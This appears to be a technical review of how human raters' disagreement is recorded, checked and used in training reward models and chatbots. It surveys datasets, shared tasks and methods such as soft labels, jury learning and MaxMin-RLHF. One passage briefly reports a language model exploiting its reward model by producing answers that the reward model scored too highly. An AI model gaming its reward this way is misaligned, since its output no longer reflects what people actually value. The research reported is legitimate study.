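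High agreement with the majority can also hide poor judgement. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) asked three recent models to choose the more natural of two English sentences. The models matched the majority of human judges on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than panels of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs where people did not support the benchmark's official answer, while a single person caught 47%. There were only 19 such pairs, and the gap was smaller in French. Judging grammar is also a different task from judging preference.

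The models also tended to make mistakes on pairs that were hard for other models. Among pairs whose official answer people supported, ten other language models did 18.9 percentage points worse on those that a model had flagged as doubtful than on the rest. An automated reviewer may therefore challenge human raters on the pairs where their judgement is most needed to correct a model.

Showing raters the model's verdict before they answer can also bias their labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 people in which suggestions from a language model did not speed up work on subjective tasks. The suggestions made people more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's. Buyers should collect the rater's own answer first and use the model only to decide which work a person should check.

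### Which raters each check catches

The table gives the likely result for four kinds of rater. The fixed answerer always picks the left response or always picks the longer one. The misled rater reads carefully but misunderstands the criterion.

| Check | Minority rater | Random clicker | Fixed answerer | Misled rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items with sides swapped | Passes | Fails | Fails if always left, passes if always longer | Passes |
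| Gold items with a defensible answer | Passes | Fails | Fails if side and length vary | Fails only if the items test the criterion |
| Time and behaviour | Usually passes | Fails if fast | Fails if fast | Passes |
| Written reasons, judged for validity | Passes | Fails unless a chatbot writes the reasons | Fails unless a chatbot writes the reasons | Fails if the reasons reveal the mistake |
| Prediction from the rater's own labels | Passes if the model understands the view | Fails only if the cut-off is well above chance | Passes | Passes |
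| Predicting another group's judgements | Passes if familiar with the group | Fails | Usually fails | May fail |
| Language model tuned to consensus | Often fails | Fails | Fails unless the model shares the habit | Usually fails |

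## Datasets and shared tasks that keep every rating

Researchers can test the checks above only on data that still include answers from raters the checks might remove. Most preference datasets can't be used for this because their creators deleted suspected spam, merged the votes on each item, or left out who gave which answer. A few public datasets keep individual ratings, and since 2021 a series of competitions has tested how well models can learn from them.

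### What a dataset has to record

An anonymous identifier for each rater lets researchers follow one person across many items, compare pairs, and look for groups of raters. HelpSteer2 has no identifiers, so researchers can see that people disagreed about a response, but not whether the same person keeps disagreeing.

Creators should also flag suspected spam instead of deleting it. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) flagged 19 raters in DICES-350 as spam for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They left these raters out of their analysis but included them in the dataset's counts, and Fleisig and colleagues could later use the flagged raters' answers to test filters.

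Readers can also check which groups the 19 flagged raters came from, because the researchers published the totals instead of removing those raters without a record. They flagged 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. The men may have been less careful, or the difference may be partly chance.

Users of a dataset also need to know where the raters came from. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes a format with a field for raters' demographics and uses DICES as an example.

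Such details can make raters identifiable. DICES links answers to an anonymous identifier, and its raters signed a consent form and could decline any demographic question. But gender, race and age group alone divide the 123 raters into 30 combinations, averaging about four people each. Someone who knew that a person had taken part might be able to find their answers. The risk is greater in PluriHarms, for which Li and colleagues recorded ten demographic traits and 21 psychological measures for each of 100 raters. Broader categories protect raters better but can hide the small groups that researchers want to find.

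### How many ratings an item needs

Suppose one person in five prefers response B, and a buyer asks n people chosen at random. The chance that none of them prefers B is

P(no one prefers B) = 0.8^n

If one person in five holds a minority view, there is a 51% chance that none of three randomly chosen raters holds it, so the buyer will miss the minority on about half of such items. It takes 14 raters to bring that chance below 5%, or 59 if only one person in twenty holds the view.

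One dissenting vote is not enough to show that a comparison is contested, since it may be a slip. Suppose a large pool has the same mix of raters as the example panel, and group A prefers response A. Response B gets 26% of the votes if the other group prefers it, and still gets 10%, all from slips, if both groups prefer A.

The buyer could mark a comparison as contested when B gets at least k of the n votes. The chance of marking one comes from the same kind of sum as the chance of a ban under Toloka's rule. The table uses the lowest k for which this rule wrongly marks fewer than 5% of agreed comparisons.

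| Ratings per item | Votes for B needed | Agreed comparisons wrongly marked | Contested comparisons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3% | 17% |
| 10 | 4 | 1% | 25% |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 62% |
| 40 | 8 | 4% | 85% |
| 104 | 17 | 3% | 99% |

With three ratings, the buyer notices the minority only if it wins the vote. About 40 ratings are enough to find most of the contested comparisons, though more would be needed if the minority were smaller or the raters more careless.

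Collecting many ratings per item is expensive. Raters for PluriHarms earned $15 an hour and typically took 65 minutes to rate 150 prompts, or about 11 cents per rating. For the same money, Li and colleagues could have bought three ratings on each of 5,000 prompts instead of 100 on each of 150. A buyer who knows which rater gave each rating can save money by combining each rater's ratings across many items. This can reveal a recurring taste, but it cannot establish what a minority thinks of a particular response.

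### The main datasets

DICES contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered detailed questions about the last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. A single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in each of 12 combinations of age group and race. They also collected a safety label from an in-house expert for each conversation. The crowd's majority disagreed with the expert in 34% of cases, mostly ones where the expert saw a danger and the crowd did not. If a buyer used the expert labels as gold answers, a rater who always matched the majority would score 66%.

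For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked people in eight regions of the world to rate how offensive online comments were. They chose half of the comments because earlier raters had tended to disagree about them. Each comment has ratings from at least three people in every region, which is enough to compare regions over many comments but, by the arithmetic above, far too few to establish a region's view of a single comment. All the comments were in English, and participants had to report that they read and wrote it well, so the raters don't represent everyone in their countries.

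PluriHarms has the simplest design because every rater scored every prompt. Li and colleagues used a language model to write variants of prompts at different levels of harm, then selected mostly borderline ones.

The three projects removed or flagged raters in ways that mostly avoid penalising unusual opinions. Davani and colleagues removed anyone who failed one of five control questions about plainly inoffensive text. Li and colleagues removed 8 of 108 participants for failing checks that told them to give a score within a stated range. Neither group, nor the DICES team, cites disagreement with other raters as a reason for removal. Davani and colleagues did exclude "I do not understand this message" answers from their analysis, about 6% of answers from North America and 2% from sub-Saharan Africa.

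Datasets of preferences between responses have far fewer raters per item. In PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, participants held their own conversations with chatbots, so usually only one person rated each response. MultiPref has four raters per comparison, two of them chosen for relevant expertise. Community Alignment, the five-country dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, is much larger, and some of its prompts went to ten or more people.

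| Dataset | Raters | Items | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 in the United States | 350 conversations | 123, or 104 without flagged raters |
| DICES-990 | 173 in the United States and India | 990 conversations | 60 to 70 |
| D3CODE | 4,309 in 21 countries | 4,554 comments | At least 24 |
| PluriHarms | 100 in the United States | 150 prompts | 100 |
| PRISM | 1,500 in 75 countries | Responses in about 8,000 conversations | Usually 1 |
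| MultiPref | 227 | 10,461 comparisons | 4 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | Nearly 200,000 comparisons | 10 or more on some prompts |

The datasets with enough ratings per item to reveal a minority view therefore contain judgements of safety or harm rather than choices between two responses. Rater identifiers only partly make up for the small number of ratings per comparison in preference datasets. Two MultiPref raters have on average 2.4 comparisons in common, too few for a useful table of pairwise agreement.

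### From one right label to a distribution

Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of shared tasks (competitions in which teams build systems from the same data and the organisers score the systems' predictions on new items). Over three editions, the organisers changed what they counted as a correct prediction.

Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 12*, used two measures. The hard measure, F1, compared a system's top answer with a single reference label. The soft measure, cross-entropy, compared the system's probabilities with the soft label:

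cross-entropy = -Σ p_k × log(q_k)

Here p_k is the share of raters who chose answer k, q_k is the probability the system assigned to it, and lower scores are better. More than 100 groups signed up, but only one submitted predictions. In the organisers' own experiments, models trained on soft labels beat models trained on majority labels by both measures on all four datasets where they compared the two. On one set of images, F1 rose from 0.646 to 0.698.

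For the second edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) used only subjective tasks, such as recognising hate speech, sexism and abuse of chatbots. They made cross-entropy the main measure because they could not assume that a true label existed, and reported F1 only as extra information. Thirty teams submitted predictions.

In one of the four datasets, three Muslim immigrants to Britain and three other people judged whether 1,120 tweets about Brexit were hate speech. Whenever all three immigrants disagreed with all three of the others, the immigrants saw hate speech and the others did not. The organisers broke ties at random, so these tweets got random hard labels that hide the disagreement between the groups. Across all four datasets, the top answers of the 14 best systems differed from the hard label 46% of the time on items where the raters were almost evenly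 split.

Raters of the goldfish poems split three to two in favour of the couplets, so the soft label is 0.6 for the couplets and 0.4 for the looser poem. The table shows how the measures differ on four possible predictions, using natural logarithms. The last column is the Manhattan distance, Σ |p_k - q_k|, which the organisers adopted later.

| Predicted probability of the couplets | Top answer | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
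|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Right | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | Right | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 0.45 | Wrong | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | Wrong | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The hard measure rewards a system that is almost certain about a near tie and fails one that comes much closer to the real split. Cross-entropy corrects this, but its scores are worse on datasets with more disagreement even when the system is equally good, because a perfect prediction scores 0.67 here and would score zero on a unanimous item. It also scores errors of the same size differently. Predictions of 0.95 and 0.25 both miss by 0.35, but 0.95 gets the worse score.

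### Predicting each rater in 2025

For the third edition, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) replaced cross-entropy with distances that are zero for a perfect prediction. It used Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for rating scales. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn the prediction into the raters' distribution, so the distance is smaller for a near miss than for a large one.

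They also added a second task, predicting the label that each rater gave. If a system correctly predicts a three-to-two split on the poems but swaps two raters with opposite preferences, its soft score is perfect, but two of its five individual predictions are wrong.

Fifteen teams submitted predictions for four datasets:

- a sarcasm dataset, with 7,036 responses rated from 1 to 6 by a pool of 872 people
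- an irony dataset, with 18,778 social media replies in nine languages and a pool of 506 raters
- a paraphrase dataset, with 500 pairs of questions that the same four people rated from -5 to 5
- the four raters' first-round labels from VariErr NLI, with their written reasons

The table compares the lowest error on each dataset with the error of a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data.

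| Dataset | Soft labels: best system | Soft labels: baseline | Individual labels: best system | Individual labels: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 (Opt-ICL) | 1.170 | 0.156 (Opt-ICL) | 0.239 |
| Irony | 0.422 (Opt-ICL) | 0.518 | 0.289 (Opt-ICL) | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 0.983 (twinhter) | 3.231 | 0.080 (twinhter) | 0.362 |
| VariErr NLI | 0.233 (twinhter) | 0.595 | 0.124 (twinhter) | 0.345 |

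Systems predicted individual raters' labels well on the two datasets with only four raters, each of whom had provided hundreds of labels and written explanations to learn from. But the test sets for those datasets had only 50 items each. On the irony dataset, the best system still got about 29% of individual labels wrong, compared with 32% for the baseline, and no other team beat the baseline significantly. The organisers suggest that the large number of raters made this task hard, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm dataset had more raters with fewer labels each, and the best system there reduced the error by about a third.

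Opt-ICL, the overall winner, trained a language model on more than 40 datasets in which raters disagreed, and then on each competition dataset. To predict a rater's label, it put as many of that rater's earlier answers as possible into the prompt. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while adding demographic details made almost no difference. Demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity, did help one team that used a smaller model. In PluriHarms, GPT-4.1 also predicted a rater's scores better from that rater's own earlier scores than from everyone's average. The typical error was 0.193 with the rater's own scores and 0.254 with the average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

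*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second. It showed GPT-4o ten of a rater's past labels, had it predict that rater's next one, and combined the predictions for all raters into a soft label. It picked up raters' habits, such as one rater's frequent use of zero on the paraphrase scale. But the models tested in the paper often predicted unanimous agreement when raters had split. For example, one post recalled the days when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and someone replied "How old are you?" More than half of the raters considered the reply ironic, although nothing in its wording suggests irony. A buyer who used such a system to find contested comparisons would probably miss many of them.

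### The organisers' doubts about evaluation

Leonardelli and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how best to evaluate predictions of ordered ratings, and whether modeling individual raters or groups is useful at all. The largest possible error on some of the new measures depends on the dataset, so scores on those measures still can't be compared across datasets. Because every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, the results don't show how well a system would predict a new person's ratings. A developer would need to know this to serve people outside its rater pool.

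Having few raters also limits what a soft score can show. Suppose 80% of people would call a reply ironic and five of them rate it. A system that predicted exactly 80% would still have an average Manhattan distance of 0.26 from the five raters' answers, because small samples vary. So part of the gap between the best irony system and a perfect score is noise that no system could predict.

The VariErr NLI task used the labels raters gave before reviewing their own reasons, so mistakes count as disagreement too. A system that predicted only the labels a rater would keep after that review could lose points.

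The shared task has run every second year so far. NLPerspectives' *Programme* for its *5th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP*, held in May 2026, lists no new edition of the task. The 2025 competition page remains open for researchers who want to test their models.

In almost all of these tasks, systems label or rate a piece of language rather than choose between two responses. The closest to preference data was a humour dataset in the 2021 edition, where five people judged which of two short texts was funnier. The organisers' model had an F1 of 0.557 and a cross-entropy of 0.728, and the only competing entry did worse on both. If the organisers used natural logarithms, as is usual, a system that always gave each text a 50% chance of being funnier would have had a better cross-entropy, 0.693.

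## Training models on disagreement

Suppose six of ten raters prefer response A in one comparison, and all ten prefer response A in another. The majority label is A in both cases, so it doesn't record the split in the first. A developer can keep that information by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, which gives response A a 0.6 probability of being preferred in the first comparison.

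The 0.6 is still ambiguous. Ten people might each be almost indifferent and lean slightly towards A, or six might firmly prefer A while four firmly prefer B. In the first case nearly everyone would accept either response, but in the second A would disappoint four people. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that anyone who has to act on a disagreement needs to know who disagrees and why, which a vote share doesn't show.

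### Training on vote shares

The simplest way to keep the split is to train on soft labels. If c_i is the share of raters who preferred response A in comparison i, and P_i is the reward model's probability that A wins, training minimises

L = -(1/N) × Σ [c_i × log(P_i) + (1 - c_i) × log(1 - P_i)]

where N is the number of comparisons. This is the cross-entropy from the first two LeWiDi competitions, used here to train a model instead of scoring one. A six-to-four split therefore pulls P towards 0.6 instead of 1.

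*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared majority labels with soft labels using a 3-billion-parameter model. After training on MultiPref, the majority-label version was more accurate on RewardBench, where most pairs have a clear winner (75.9% against 71.7%), but less accurate on PPE-P, a test based on people's votes between chatbot responses (57.1% against 59.3%). After training on HelpSteer3, the soft-label version did slightly better on both tests.

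The difference was larger when Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a small language model. When the reward model had been trained on majority labels, the quality of the language model's answers soon fell, as measured by a separate reward model, because the language model had learned to produce answers that its own reward model scored too highly. With soft labels, they saw no rapid decline.

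The loss above is linear in c_i, so a single vote from a randomly chosen rater gives the same loss on average as the true vote share. A buyer can therefore spread 10,000 votes over 10,000 comparisons and still train towards the right probabilities, without paying for the high overlap that soft labels seem to need. In *CharacterFlywheel*, one random label per comparison likewise worked about as well as any other choice.

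The buyer does need overlap to check the result because, as in the LeWiDi tests, a small sample of votes makes even a perfect model look wrong. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proves that this sampling error adds the same expected amount to every model's score, so it makes all models look worse without changing which one is best.

Spam is a more serious problem. If 15% of raters click at random, a response that every careful rater prefers gets about 92.5% of the votes. A majority vote would usually remove that error, but a soft label keeps it. Developers who train on soft labels therefore need repeated items and fair gold items more than those who train on majority labels do.

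### Rewards with a spread

Training on every vote does not ensure that a reward model detects contested comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* tested this on 500 unseen comparisons from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

One model learned from aggregated ratings to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, and by 0.86 when most called a tie. When raters had significant preferences for opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, nearly as large as when they agreed. Training on all the individual votes did not solve this problem. On MultiPref, it made the Bradley-Terry model less certain even when raters agreed, lowering the average probability it gave the winner from 0.79 to 0.67.

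The alternative in *Diverging Preferences* is to predict a distribution of rewards for each response, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between the rewards of A and B then has a normal distribution with

mean = μ_A - μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² - 2ρ × σ_A × σ_B

Here ρ accounts for people judging similar responses similarly, and is larger when more raters call a tie. A difference between -0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything higher as a significant preference for A. The limits for B are the same with the signs reversed. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares of raters giving each answer are from the actual shares.

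If the difference has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 50% of raters will prefer A, 48% will call a tie and 2% will prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, the model still predicts 50% for A, but 31% for B and 19% for ties. A single pair of scores cannot distinguish mild opinion from divided opinion.

The table shows how often each model matched raters' preferences and how well it detected comparisons on which they significantly disagreed. The second measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a random contested comparison as more contested than a random one on which raters agreed, so guessing scores 0.5.

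| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model on each dataset raised the AUROC for detecting contested comparisons by about 0.16 over the best Bradley-Terry model, with little or no loss of accuracy. This is a real gain, since the Bradley-Terry models did no better than guessing, but a model with an AUROC of 0.615 still ranks a contested comparison below an agreed one 38% of the time. A buyer could use such a model to choose which comparisons deserve more raters, but not to replace those raters.

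Distributional models also need more than a record of which response won. That record can't determine the size of the spread, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels for each response, which record whether its quality passes a low bar and a high bar. These labels give two equations for the two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation.

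In their experiments, another reward model or a language model supplied the extra labels. With labels from one DeepSeek model, accuracy after training on MultiPref rose to 80.4% on RewardBench but was 58.2% on PPE-P, slightly below the 59.3% achieved with plain soft labels. The method may have worked partly by copying the labeling model's preferences, and the spread it learns need not match disagreement among people.

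Khorasani and colleagues modify DPO by dividing the preference gap by a scale learned for each prompt, so that uncertain prompts have less influence. Their best version beat ordinary DPO in 68% of comparisons on one set of prompts, with a reward model as the judge. But that version also used the strength of raters' preferences and corrected for response length, so the result does not show how much the uncertainty scale contributed. They warn that the scale may reflect errors in the models used to estimate it as well as doubt among raters.

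### One output per rater

A developer who knows which rater gave each label can train a model to predict each person's answers. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this with a small language model that had a shared body and a separate output for each rater. The loss adds up the errors on the labels that raters actually gave:

L = -Σ_i Σ_j log P_j(y_ij)

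Here y_ij is rater j's label for item i, P_j is the probability from that rater's output, and the inner sum covers only the raters who judged the item. All the labels train the shared body, and each output learns one rater's habits. To get a single answer, the developer takes a vote among the predicted labels after training, rather than among the raters' labels before it.

They tested the method on 27,665 social media posts that 18 raters had labelled as hateful or not, with about three labels per post. Its F1 score against the majority label was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. They suggest that majority labels are less consistent, because two posts containing the same slur can get opposite labels when different raters judge them. Training took 22.3 minutes, compared with 20.5 for the majority-label model. Training a separate model for each rater took 158.4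 minutes and gave a lower F1 score of 53.5, because some raters had too few labels.

The shortage of labels per rater also affected the shared model. On emotion labels from 82 raters, it beat training on majority labels for only two of six emotions. After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, although the differences were mostly within the variation between runs. MultiPref averages only about 184 labels per rater, so this approach would probably work poorly there.

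Grouping raters can help when each has given few labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters by how far they agree and models the clusters. This performed better than training on majority labels or modelling every rater individually, and it took less computation. A rater with an unusual view could still end up in a cluster that does not represent that view.

### Juries and the problem of noise

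Jury learning lets a developer decide whose predicted answers count. Gordon and colleagues built a version for detecting toxic comments, which works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict a rater's score from the comment, the rater's identity and his or her demographic groups.
2. Choose the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men.
3. Draw raters who fit that description, predict each one's score for a new comment, and take the average.
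4. Repeat the draw many times and use the median of the juries' averages.

The training data contained scores from 17,280 raters, five per comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. On comments that were not in the training data, the model's average error in predicting an individual's score was 0.61 points. A standard model that predicted one score per comment for all raters had an error of 0.90, and one that used only the rater's demographic groups had an error of 0.81. The improvement was largest for Black raters, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

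These results partly answer the objection that modelling individual raters means fitting their noise. If raters differed only through random slips, knowing who they were would not help predict their scores on new comments. The best systems in LeWiDi-2025 are further evidence that raters have learnable habits. In both cases, as with Dutta and colleagues' filter, a predictable rater may still be careless.

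Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 moderators whose juries they could analyse gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their share in the original data. Decisions made with these juries differed from a standard classifier's in 14% of cases, though some of the differences may have come from the more accurate model rather than the new juries.

The method makes the choice of voters explicit but does not justify it. On a contested comparison in the example panel, the response that group B prefers would get 26% of the votes on average from a jury that matched the pool, and 50% from a jury with six members from each group. Which figure is more correct depends on whom the developer decides the model should serve.

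### Several reward models without rater identities

For datasets that do not record who gave each vote, Halpern and colleagues train a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the raters' vote shares. If model j has weight α_j, the predicted share for response A is

p̂ = Σ α_j × [1 if model j scores A above B, otherwise 0]

and training tries to minimise the average of (p̂ - p)², where p is the observed share. They add one model at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and then adjust the weights.

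When raters split six to four on a comparison, two models with opposite preferences and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 together have no error. A single model that always predicts the majority choice has a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16. On four datasets, sets of only two to four models had a lower error than the best possible majority-predicting model. That is a weak baseline, because a single Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels can also predict 0.6. The advantage of several models is that each can guide the training of a language model with its own consistent style.

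These models do not necessarily correspond to real groups. Suppose two comparisons each split 60% to 40%. The same people could be in the minority both times, or nobody could be in it twice, and the vote shares would be identical. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim only to match the shares.

They also address the worry that keeping every view means keeping extreme or hateful ones. They give each reward model a disagreement score, the chance that it ranks two responses differently from a randomly chosen rater, and prove that removing the extreme outliers need not harm the match very much. But this is another form of scoring by consensus. If the example panel made no slips, a model that matched group A's preferences would score 6% and one that matched group B's would score 24%. A limit of three times the lowest possible score would remove group B's model.

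### Helping the worst-off group

A developer with several reward models still has to decide how to combine them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is least satisfied. They first find the groups by expectation-maximisation, here alternating between assigning raters to the reward model that best fits their choices and retraining each model on its raters. They then look for the language model π that achieves

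max over π of [min over u of E(r_u) - β × KL(π, π_ref)]

where E(r_u) is the average reward that π's answers receive from group u. The last term is the usual RLHF penalty for moving too far from the starting model, π_ref.

Suppose group A gives one response a reward of 1 and another a reward of 0, group B does the opposite, and both give a third response 0.6. If 80% of people belong to group A, its favourite has the highest average reward, 0.8, but group B gives that response 0. The worst-off rule selects the third response, whose lowest reward from either group is 0.6, so it can find compromises that averaging would miss.

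Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model, which in effect averages the groups' preferences, must leave a gap between what a distinct group wants and what it gets. The guaranteed minimum gap grows as the group's share of the data shrinks. In their experiment with film reviews, the majority cared about positive sentiment and the minority about brevity, and ordinary RLHF produced positive answers that were not concise. They constructed these groups themselves, and *Diverging Preferences* notes that earlier work in this area generally relied on simulated disagreements.

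The rule protects every group equally, regardless of its size or preferences. The worst-off group could be a cluster of raters who always pick the longer response, or one that prefers demeaning jokes. Better checks on raters would help with those who always pick the longer response. For those who prefer demeaning jokes, the developer has to decide which preferences it is willing to serve, and these experiments cannot determine the answer.

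*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions whether the method stays fair when the minority supplies very little data. *MPO* (2025) notes that training several reward models is expensive and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

### Declining to rank contested responses

Instead of choosing a side, a developer can leave contested responses unranked. Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, sort items into tiers and compare only items in different tiers. They maximise the number of such comparisons, on the condition that

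share of people who prefer j to i ≤ τ, whenever i is in a higher tier than j

where τ is a limit below one half. With τ at 0.2, responses that split raters six to four share a tier. With τ at 0.4, the more popular one ranks higher.

To find the tiers, the algorithm draws an arrow from i to j whenever the share of people who like i at least as much as j is greater than τ. Items that can reach each other by following arrows go in the same tier. This can hide some agreement. If everyone prefers A to C, but people split evenly between A and B and between B and C, all three items end up in the same tier.

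Kadekodi and colleagues trained a small classifier on labels from five raters in DICES-350 and compared its predictions with the judgements of the other 118. The average error, which counts false alarms and missed cases equally, was 39.9% with labels from their method and 44.5% with labels from Borda, a standard voting rule. The error was 40% or less for about 60% of the other raters under their method, compared with about 20% under either Borda or a majority vote. However, the 123 raters appear to include the 19 whom the dataset's creators flagged as spam, so at least 14 of the 118 raters used to measure error may have answered carelessly.

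The method works poorly with sparse data. It treats missing votes as ties to avoid rankings that later votes might overturn, so it can put every item in one tier. And a developer who trains only on the pairs that the method ranks is again filtering out contested comparisons.

### Several acceptable answers

Even a method that represents every group's favourite response can miss others that people would accept but did not choose. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can reasonably be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They argue that methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce such answers to one if they end by selecting a single target.

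Twenty Malaysian participants marked responses as acceptable or not, without having to choose a favourite. Each of 107 prompts had three responses, and three people judged each one. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority found at least two responses acceptable, so picking one winner would have discarded the other acceptable ones.

That percentage cannot show that the answers reflect different cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. Chua and colleagues give examples in which participants rejected the winning response and had coherent local or practical justifications for its rivals. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so they argue for their claim about diversity-aware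 methods but do not test it.

The study does identify a gap in preference labels, since a six-to-four vote does not show whether the four raters would reject the winning response or just like it slightly less. Asking raters whether each response is acceptable would distinguish the two cases. When everyone accepts both responses, choosing one does little harm on a single occasion, but always choosing the same perspective would gradually hide the other from users.

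### A system still has to answer

Training that preserves disagreement postpones the choice between views until the chatbot has to reply. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use several models. The system can show or combine several views, choose the model that fits a user's stated preference, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight.

These options have different drawbacks. If 60% of users want response A and 40% want B, always giving A satisfies 60% of them. Choosing at random in those proportions satisfies only 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²), although it gives every user some chance of getting the response they want. Asking users what they want could satisfy nearly all of them, but it takes their time and may reinforce the views they already hold. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested issues a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than any of the three.

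The tests used to compare chatbots can discourage such approaches. In *Diverging Preferences*, a language model acting as judge named a winner in 76% of the MultiPref comparisons where raters strongly disagreed, slightly more often than where they agreed. When prompts were ambiguous, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked the user to clarify. A developer who optimises for that judge would therefore push the model towards covering several interpretations rather than asking for clarification.

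### What developers are known to use

Developers of leading models have published little about how they handle split votes. Halpern and colleagues say that several high-profile projects have trained only on two-way majority labels and discarded vote shares as noise. This fits Lambert's account of training on chosen and rejected responses. Meta used the strength of raters' preferences when it trained Llama 2, but the strength of one rater's preference doesn't show how many others disagreed.

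Developers may have adopted some of these methods since then without saying so, as Chalkidis found that their later reports contain little about human preference data. The public experiments are also much smaller than commercial training. *Diverging Preferences*, Fang and colleagues, and Halpern and colleagues trained reward models with at most about 8 billion parameters. Most of the evidence for per-rater models and juries comes from classifying social media posts.
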